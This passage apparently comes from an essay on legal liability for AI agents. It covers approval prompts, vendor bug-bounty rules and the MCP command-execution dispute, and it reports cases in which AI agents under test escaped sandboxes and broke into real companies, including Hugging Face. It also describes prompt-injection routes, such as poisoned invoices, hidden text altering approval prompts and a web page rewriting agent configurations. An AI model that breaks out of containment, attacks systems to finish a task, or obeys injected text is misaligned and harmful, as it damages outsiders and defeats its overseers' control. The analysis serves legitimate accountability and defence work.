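The reply to Elish is that some clicks are real decisions. If an approval prompt plainly shows that the agent will send $40,000 to an account the firm has never used, the user knows enough to stop and check. He may also be the only one who can check, since the vendor does not know whether the firm ordered anything. If the vendor were responsible for every unwise approval, it would have to answer for facts it could not have known.

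A click should therefore count for more when the prompt was accurate, readable and rare enough to stand out, and when the person had the time and authority to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, offers some support for this. Its participants cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. Time and fatigue affected how closely they monitored the agent. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked for. A prompt designed that way could warn an employee that he had asked the agent only to check an invoice and that it was about to pay one.

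People seem to judge larger decisions more carefully. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although they approve nearly all its individual requests. Users presumably reject some of those plans because they are poor rather than dangerous. But the difference suggests that people would pay more attention to a few requests about important choices than to a constant stream of small ones.

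Users who turn off approval prompts have also made a choice, and a vendor that clearly warned them can fairly say that they accepted some risk, particularly if it offered a safer alternative. The argument is weaker if that alternative meant hundreds of interruptions or, as Anthropic says of its sandbox, a lot of maintenance. When a vendor makes automatic review the default, it takes over much of the user's job. In Anthropic's test, its classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands without a user approving them.

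When a deceived employee approves something at work, responsibility may shift to the employer even if the employee is not to blame. If a firm authorises its bookkeeper to approve payments, outsiders can usually treat her approval as the firm's. Whether she deserves discipline depends on whether she ignored a warning or broke a rule she could realistically have followed.

### The employee who pressed "approve"

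In variant D, the prompt showed the correct amount, the payee's name, the full account number and a warning that the firm had never paid this account before. The employee approved the payment because a fraudster posing as a supplier had phoned him to say that its bank details had changed. The agent worked properly, and the vendor has no flaw to fix. The firm is best placed to prevent this fraud, for example by requiring staff to call the supplier back on a number the firm already had on file, or by having a second person approve large payments to new accounts.

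If the firm had such a rule and the employee ignored it, he deserves some of the blame. If the firm let one person approve $40,000 based on a phone call, it bears most of the responsibility for prevention. It would have faced the same danger with an ordinary online bank account. Whether a bank or insurer reimburses a deceived payer is a separate matter that depends on payment rules and the wording of the policy.

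The vendor bears more responsibility if the prompt said only "Pay invoice 1182?" and left out the change of account. The fraudster still deceived the employee, but the prompt omitted the detail most likely to expose the fraud. The vendor should change the prompt and tell its other customers about the omission. To establish what the employee saw, the firm would need a record of the prompt as it appeared on screen, because the log would read "approved" in either case.

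The fraudster might also have hidden text in the invoice that led the agent to add "bank details verified" to the prompt the employee saw. The employee would then have relied on a statement that appeared to come from the firm's own software, and Variant D would have become partly a prompt injection. The vendor could not reasonably call this simple human error, because it controls how the prompt is put together and could have ordinary code fill in the bank details and their status without using any text from the model.

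## Who answers when an agent breaks into a system without being told to?

In variant E of the $40,000 loss, the agent breaks into a supplier's system while reconciling an invoice. Nobody attacked or misused the agent, and nobody was deceived. The agent may have exploited a vulnerability in the supplier's software, which the supplier should fix, but the vulnerability doesn't explain why a bookkeeping agent was attacking a supplier.

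In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The tests measured hacking ability, so the companies had told the models to attack something. But the targets were supposed to be simulated, and nobody had told the models to attack real companies.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

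The agents were OpenAI's, and they were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke into its systems with the help of users' credentials they found online.

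Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, collected credentials, and copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

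OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It took that service offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about two days, the agents had reached the internet again.

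OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

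In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company. The model took that company's credentials and used them to gain further access. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

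The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. The research model stopped, but Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the way it and Irregular ran the tests. That seems fair for a model that had been misinformed, but less so for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised that the system was real.

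Meta's incident also involved Irregular. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a test and, in Meta's words, "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", as quoted by Shepparton News. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. That would be worse than copying data, because the victim would have to find and reverse every change.

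Anthropic went furthest in accepting responsibility, saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had shared in the mistake. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident", and the company pledged to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. But a company can accept responsibility for fixing its tests without agreeing to pay for the damage, and OpenAI is now contesting two lawsuits.

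### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued instead on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court.

The nonprofit LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show that it was itself injured. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites as its injury the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. This looks like a weak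 point, since the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST is seeking a court order against further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in the same court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means unreasonably endangering the public's safety or health. The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of gains and fines of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

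OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support that description, but they don't rule out carelessness across the industry. On 22 November, Bonta repeated his charge that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Both cases appear to be at an early stage. Even if both succeed, Hugging Face may receive nothing, because neither claimant is reported to be seeking compensation for it.

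On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

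The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test in the real world. That argument is strongest for a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, if the model was already on the market during the tests.

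### Why the hacking laws fit badly

Stan (2026) observes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had broken into Hugging Face. But AI developer Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

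Nobody had given the agents permission to enter, so authorisation, the issue in *Van Buren*, is not the main difficulty. Deciding who accessed the systems may not be hard either. OpenAI ran these agents itself, in its own research environment, so it is a much better candidate than Perplexity was in the Amazon case.

These laws are hard to apply here because they require a particular state of mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally punishes intentional or knowing access, and the Californian provisions that LASST cites require knowledge. The agents wrote things that would incriminate a human hacker. One described a plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to LASST's complaint. But no court treats a model as a person who can commit a crime, so a claimant has to show what people at the company knew or intended.

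LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Someone is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. The events of June and early July help LASST's case, because OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

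But knowing that agents might escape is different from knowing that they would enter another company's systems. OpenAI also added protections before it restarted the tests, and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand how the agents were communicating. These facts look more like evidence of poor precautions than of deliberate blindness, so they would probably better support a negligence claim, though Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring one.

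### Negligence and the comparison with employees

A negligence claim does not depend on intent. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result. Anthropic has listed some of the precautions that might have prevented its incidents, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. A company that skips those precautions now will find it harder to defend itself than one that skipped them in April 2026, when few people had thought about the danger.

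The standard of care is therefore still changing. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warn that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards settle. US courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a defendant might argue that the cost of replacing credentials or investigating an intrusion is such a loss.

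Claimants may also turn to agency and employment law. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Similarly, the agents broke into Hugging Face to complete a task that OpenAI had assigned them. However, the rule assumes that the employee committed a wrong, and a model has no legal duties to breach.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent had authorised its conduct. A court has already allowed discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. But that tool was doing the job its customers had bought it for. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to, the company can truthfully say it did not authorise the break-in. If courts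 asked only whether the agent was doing its assigned work, the company would be liable however careful it had been, which comes close to strict liability.

### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the claimant. LASST relies on this law to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

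AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant must still sue on some other ground, such as negligence or breach of a statute. Defendants can dispute that their conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The law has no rule for dividing a loss among a developer, a vendor and an operator, all of whom it may cover.

It is less clear whether AB 316 helps to prove knowledge. OpenAI could avoid the forbidden argument and say that none of its staff knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. A court would probably still require LASST to prove that they knew, even if LASST objected that this was the same excuse in different words. The computer-crime law requires the claimant to prove knowledge, so denying it is not quite the same as raising a defence.

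### Should liability be strict?

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. US courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals and to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain seriously risky however careful people are. Testing a model's ability to hack with its safeguards off resembles blasting in that the company chooses the risk and gets most of the benefit, while strangers bear some of the danger and have no say. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly says that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

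The best argument for strict liability is probably that negligence is hard for victims to prove. A victim has to show which precautions the company skipped, and the company holds the records. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to his complaint. An ordinary business would have less leverage than a state attorney general, but under strict liability it would only have to show whose agent had done the damage.

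Strict liability would also give developers a reason to take precautions that courts would not think to require, or to run dangerous tests less often.

On the other side, the tests exist to protect the public. Developers run them to learn what a model can do before they release it, and if they had to pay heavily for every accident, they might test less. They might also be less willing to look for past accidents, since they would have to pay for each intrusion they found. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and told organisations about intrusions they would otherwise not have known about.

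This is a serious objection, but lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep and review test records, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the accident. Some victims also had poor security. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login. A court could reduce those victims' compensation without abandoning strict liability.

Extending strict liability to everyone who uses an agent is harder to justify. Courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and asking an agent to process invoices is becoming common. A small business also cannot examine a model's training or run its own safety tests. The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger against a developer that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack than against a firm that buys a finished product.

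### The supplier's $40,000

In variant E, the agent is a finished product rather than a model under test. OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught or blocked what their models did in the tests. If they are right, variant E should be less likely than an accident during testing. It would also be harder to excuse, because the developer could not say it had switched off the safeguards to measure the model's abilities.

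OpenAI's report describes an incident that resembles variant E more closely than the Hugging Face intrusion does. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not access. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried and failed to compromise an internal service to reach the internet. OpenAI published this account in August 2026, so a developer or vendor can hardly claim now that nobody could foresee an agent attacking a system to finish office work. The 20-person firm could make that claim more plausibly, because few small businesses read technical reports on AI tests.

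The supplier would probably fail if it accused the firm or the employee of computer crime. If the agent ran on the firm's computers, a court following the Perplexity ruling might well say that the firm had accessed the supplier's system, but nobody at the firm intended the break-in or knew about it. The firm might need its logs to show this, because the intrusion would look to the supplier like an attack by a customer.

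A civil claim is more likely to succeed, and the supplier would probably start with the firm, the only company involved that it knows. In California, neither the firm, the vendor nor the model developer could defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. The supplier could argue that the firm was negligent in giving the agent a command line and open internet access for a task that required only an invoice and the firm's own records. If the firm had used the vendor's default settings, it could reply that the vendor was the negligent party.

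The firm could fare worse if the court compared the agent to an employee. A bookkeeper who broke into a supplier's accounts to check an invoice would arguably be doing the firm's work, though very badly, and the firm might have to pay even if it had supervised her properly. Although this seems hard on a small business that could not have tested the model, the firm chose to use an agent and benefited from its work, and the supplier had even less control over it.

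Whoever pays, the firm cannot correct the model's behaviour. Under the boundary test, the vendor has a vulnerability to fix only if the agent escaped a sandbox that should have blocked access to the supplier's network. Either way, the vendor should warn its other customers, because their agents may run on the same model. The model developer should train the model to stop when it cannot finish a task with the access it has.

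## What do vendors' bug-reporting rules and warnings cover, and what do they leave out?

Vendors can warn customers only about the dangers they know of in an agent, and they often learn of these from outside researchers. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no reporting channel at 96 (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their reporting rules.

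Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting channels on the web, on the main bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

Companies that supply models did much better than average. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. At the other extreme, 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms had no reporting channel, possibly because those products are harder for attackers to reach.

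### Which problems do vendors accept?

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the 48 policies accepted or excluded each type of problem. These types include model extraction, which means stealing a model or details of how it works, and jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to do something its safeguards normally prevent. They also include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

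| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%.)

These percentages describe a small group of companies that had already thought about the subject. The 71% for prompt injection means that policies accepted it in ten of 14 mentions. So at most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, promised in writing to consider such a report.

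Vendors were most willing to accept problems they had defined by their result, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, and less willing to accept those defined by a technique, such as jailbreaking, or by bad content. The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight vendors, was that the reporter could not show enough harm. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such problems could not be reproduced consistently.

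Vendors' bug-reporting rules exclude much of the harm that reaches the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on the press, so it probably overstates the share of such incidents. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least keep track of such content, though they do not argue that bug bounties should cover it.

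The study sorts vendors into three profiles. It calls 46 "proactive" because they explain how to report AI problems, though some offer only an unpaid channel. Another 115 are "silent", meaning they have a channel but have not updated their rules for AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a slightly misleading name because 96 of them had no channel and only seven expressly refused AI reports.

A vendor whose rules don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still accept a report of one. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rules on them but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The lack of rules mainly affects researchers, who have to do the work before finding out whether the vendor wants it.

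Researchers may also not know which company to tell. If an invoice agent obeys hidden text, the weakness could be in the vendor's harness or in a model the vendor bought from someone else. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors either forward such reports to the model's supplier or name the supplier so that researchers can contact it. Naming the supplier would also help customers, because a firm that knows which model its agent uses can look up how well that model resists injection.

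### Google: flaws, abuse risks and content

Google has long separated security vulnerabilities from what it calls abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network may let people check which of their contacts have an account. Without a limit on checks, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge list of users. Google would want to keep the feature and add a limit, whereas it would want to close a security loophole altogether.

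Google also ran a programme for what it classed as abuse risks. Under a March 2025 version of the rules, the programme paid between $100 and $13,337 per report, depending on the attack's probability and likely impact. It accepted reports of prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or property.

In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug-reward programme for AI products. Two of its security managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The programme covers problems in which interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Its categories include harmful actions by an AI product ("rogue actions"), theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, and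 model theft.

Google's largest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Google Search. A good and original report can raise the payment to $30,000. Google puts its coding agent, Jules, in a lower tier. According to SecurityWeek, one panel now reviews every report and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security rules. Whether a report is labelled abuse or security therefore matters much less to a researcher than it used to.

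The programme still excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and copyright problems, which Google asks people to report through the product's feedback button. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its harm is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many of them.

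The last two reasons are practical and fairly convincing, but the first does not account for hostile customers. The group that talked Claude Code into attacking other organisations did so in its own sessions, using what was effectively a jailbreak, and the people it harmed were outsiders. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks do real damage and say that Google works on defences against them, but a researcher who finds one has little financial reason to tell Google. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bug bounty to cover ways around its models' safeguards.

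### OpenAI: a second programme and a threshold

Until recently, OpenAI treated weaknesses in its models much as Google treats jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote its earlier explanation that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". People could report them through a separate channel, but OpenAI paid nothing for these reports.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme. It accepts reports of problems that carry a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". One such problem is text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. Reports of someone gaining access beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so a researcher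 who picks the wrong one should not lose out.

A hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. Some rule of this kind is understandable. Brown and Jaycox explain that when staff at Google fail to reproduce an attack, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong, whether they have made a mistake, or whether the attack works "about once every hundred times".

Still, 50% is a high threshold for an attack that takes almost no money or effort to repeat. Even the fake restructuring email that OpenAI uses to illustrate the danger would only just have met it. As models become more resistant, more of the remaining attacks may fall below the threshold but still be worth a criminal's time. OpenAI could instead ask for a certain number of successes in a fixed number of attempts, which would make a report checkable without excluding attacks that usually fail.

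OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from the public programme, though it periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It will consider a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix favours problems that an engineer can repair over those inherent in the model.

If the invoice agent behind the $40,000 loss were a Google product, the poisoned invoice in variant C would probably count as an attack that changes a victim's data or account. OpenAI would accept the same attack if the invoice worked at least half the time. Neither company would be likely to pay for a report of variant B, in which an employee uses a permission he was given, because nothing in the product went wrong. Variant E, in which the agent breaks into a supplier's system unprompted, might qualify at OpenAI, which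 accepts other harmful actions by its agents if the reporter can show "plausible and material harm". That category is useful because few of the older definitions cover such a break-in.

### What depends on the label

A vendor that accepts a report may pay the researcher for it. Of the 264 companies in the study by Piao and colleagues, 33 published what they would pay for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. Published prices don't give a researcher a right to be paid. Google says the decision to pay is "entirely at our discretion" and that it can cancel its programme at any time.

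Even an accepted report is not guaranteed to lead to a fix. In the first year of Google's AI rewards program, researchers sent more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that for Google's other products.

A label can also trigger a deadline for the vendor to respond. Among companies whose policies mentioned AI, 65% made some commitment on response time, compared with 31% of the other companies with policies. But a promise to answer within a week doesn't commit a company to fixing the flaw by any particular date. Researchers usually have obligations too. Google pays only those who give it time to fix a problem before they publish, although Brown and Jaycox insist that "we buy bugs, not silence".

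When a vendor rejects a report, the researcher has no fix to wait for and good reason to publish. Operators may then learn about the problem from a security company's blog instead of the vendor's advisory. The blog may be accurate, but the company often has a product to sell and may not know which versions or settings are affected.

### How an AI flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE entry gives a flaw a public record that doesn't depend on the vendor's website. The CVE Program leaves most decisions to numbering authorities, which include large vendors, security companies and the code-hosting site GitHub. These authorities apply the programme's definition of a vulnerability whether or not the flaw involves a language model.

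A flaw can receive a CVE number even if customers don't install the affected software. EchoLeak received one, although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. A jailbreak that produces only rude text probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't give anyone access to anything.

The vendor's opinion matters but isn't final, as the entries for Hermes showed. In other projects, maintainers have more control in practice. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, get vulnerability numbers through GitHub when they prepare an advisory, according to the project's security policy. If they decide a report does not describe a vulnerability, they will probably never start that process.

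### The dispute over MCP

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most makers of coding agents have since adopted it. An agent can use MCP to reach a tool on its own computer or on another one. For a tool on the same computer, MCP usually uses a method called STDIO, in which the agent's software starts the tool by running a command from a configuration file.

Researchers at the security company OX Security objected that the official MCP software runs whatever command it finds there. If the command does not start a working tool, the software reports an error, but only after running the command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP.

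The behaviour becomes dangerous when someone other than the computer's owner can write the configuration. OX began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users supply the command, and found that the server would run any command they entered. In the coding tool Windsurf, a malicious web page could lead the AI assistant to change the configuration, and Windsurf would then run the new command without asking the developer.

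OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which is good evidence that the problem was real. Its estimate of 200,000 vulnerable installations is less well supported. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX found about 7,000 on the public internet and extrapolated from those.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. It later proposed several changes, including a list of permitted commands, a setting developers would have to switch on before using riskier commands, and a system in which MCP would start only tools described in an approved manifest. Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post that also promotes its author's security product, quotes Anthropic as telling OX that the design "does represent a secure default".

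ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes another reply, in which Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the user could approve or deny "the file change". This reply seems to be about coding assistants that edit the configuration, and it does not address a web application that accepts commands from strangers.

Anthropic considers anyone who can edit the configuration already trusted to run commands on the computer. STDIO exists to start other programs, so a strict limit on what it may start could stop legitimate tools from working, or an attacker could get around it by hiding the harmful command inside a permitted program. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, explains that the maintainers also wanted MCP to remain a general standard that leaves such choices to developers. LangChain, whose software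 GPT Researcher used, likewise said that application developers were responsible for checking untrusted input.

OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix the same danger. One example was Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers had roughly followed Anthropic's recommendation by allowing only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction by giving one of the permitted programs an unexpected option.

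The Flowise case suggests that careful developers can fail, so a warning to developers is not enough. It also weakens the case for one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted commands in MCP itself, because such a list could fail in the same way. Starting only tools from an approved manifest looks like a better remedy, though it would make it harder for developers to try out their own tools. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which is evidence that developers can manage the risk.

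OX published its findings on 15 April 2026. Its table lists CVEs for ten products built on MCP, three of which had been patched, and none for MCP itself. VentureBeat found no change to the design by 1 May. A July copy of the MCP project's security policy still had the trust boundary in the same place. According to the policy, a tool started through STDIO "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the project does not promise to protect the computer from it.

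Classifying the flaw as the application's is defensible, because MCP never promised to protect an application that lets strangers write commands. The application's developer should fix it, and the CVE entry belongs to the application. But this is less satisfactory as a way to prevent further cases. When many independent developers make the same mistake with the same component, its maintainers are in the best position to make that mistake less likely. They could set a safer default without admitting to a vulnerability.

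Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports, so by the time of the dispute it was not the only party that could have acted. OX still took its complaint to Anthropic, and Anthropic answered it. An operator could easily have been confused about who was responsible for the standard.

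### What a useful warning has to state

Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated MCP's security guidance to say that developers should use STDIO adapters "with caution". The OX researchers complained that this "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive, credited Anthropic for the change but told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control".

The larger weakness of "with caution" is that developers cannot tell whether they have complied. The July policy is more useful because it says that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a tool with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is more precise still about access tokens, the credentials that programs present to one another, and gives a rule that developers can check their own software against. It forbids an MCP server from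 accepting a token meant for another service and passing it on, because the next service could misidentify who is making the request.

An agent's documentation should begin with the boundaries the vendor commits to enforcing and identify any safety features that are not boundaries, as Nous Research's current policy for Hermes does. The vendor should repeat that a feature is not a boundary wherever it describes that feature, including in the setup guide.

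Vendors should also document their defaults, so that an operator can find out without experimenting what a new installation can reach and what it will do without asking for approval. OpenClaw's conflicting accounts of its approval default would have made that difficult. If a vendor changes a default, it should tell existing customers as well as new ones.

Vendors should also publish how often attacks still succeed. A firm that follows general advice to be careful still doesn't know how much risk remains. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for their models, but buyers need results for the whole agent with the settings they will use, and the number of attempts the testers made.

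Finally, the vendor should name the uses it does not support. "Do not connect this agent to a public mailbox without a full sandbox" is a clear limit. But a vendor that advertises an agent for handling email can't sensibly list incoming email as unsupported. If the product's main use is unsafe under its default settings, the vendor should change the settings.

Approval prompts are also warnings, and often the only ones a user sees. According to flyingpenguin, Cursor replied to OX that the user "must click accept" before a change to the MCP configuration takes effect. VentureBeat objects that such a prompt may omit the essential fact that the change will run a command.

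For the 20-person firm, all of this could fit on a page. The vendor of the invoice agent would explain that text in an incoming email can mislead the model. It would also explain that ordinary code can check each payee against the firm's records, but that this check is off by default. It would state how many of its test invoices produced a false payment with the check on and with it off, and would tell customers not to let the agent pay anyone while the check is off. The firm's owner could then compare those figures with another vendor's before giving either agent access to the bank account.

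## Can a vendor be liable for a weakness it warned about?

Suppose the vendor gave the 20-person firm that page of warnings, and the firm still bought the invoice agent, left the payee check off and lost $40,000 to a poisoned invoice. If the firm asked for its money back, the vendor would probably point to the warnings.

In the European Union and the United States, a warning does not always excuse an unsafe design. But the strictest rules for vendors mainly protect people who suffer injury or property damage. Because the firm has only lost money, it would probably have to rely on its contract, where a warning or disclaimer helps the vendor much more.

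### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which each member state has to write into its own law, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the vendor's servers. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, it will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

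Agents already on sale will stay under the 1985 rules unless the vendor substantially modifies them, which a software update can do. A vendor that puts a new model into an old agent might therefore bring it under the new directive, if the change creates risks that the vendor did not foresee in its original assessment.

A company that sells someone else's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The model developer may also be liable if the model is a defective component of the agent. The victim can claim the full amount from either company without working out whether the harness or the model was more to blame, and the two companies then divide the cost between themselves.

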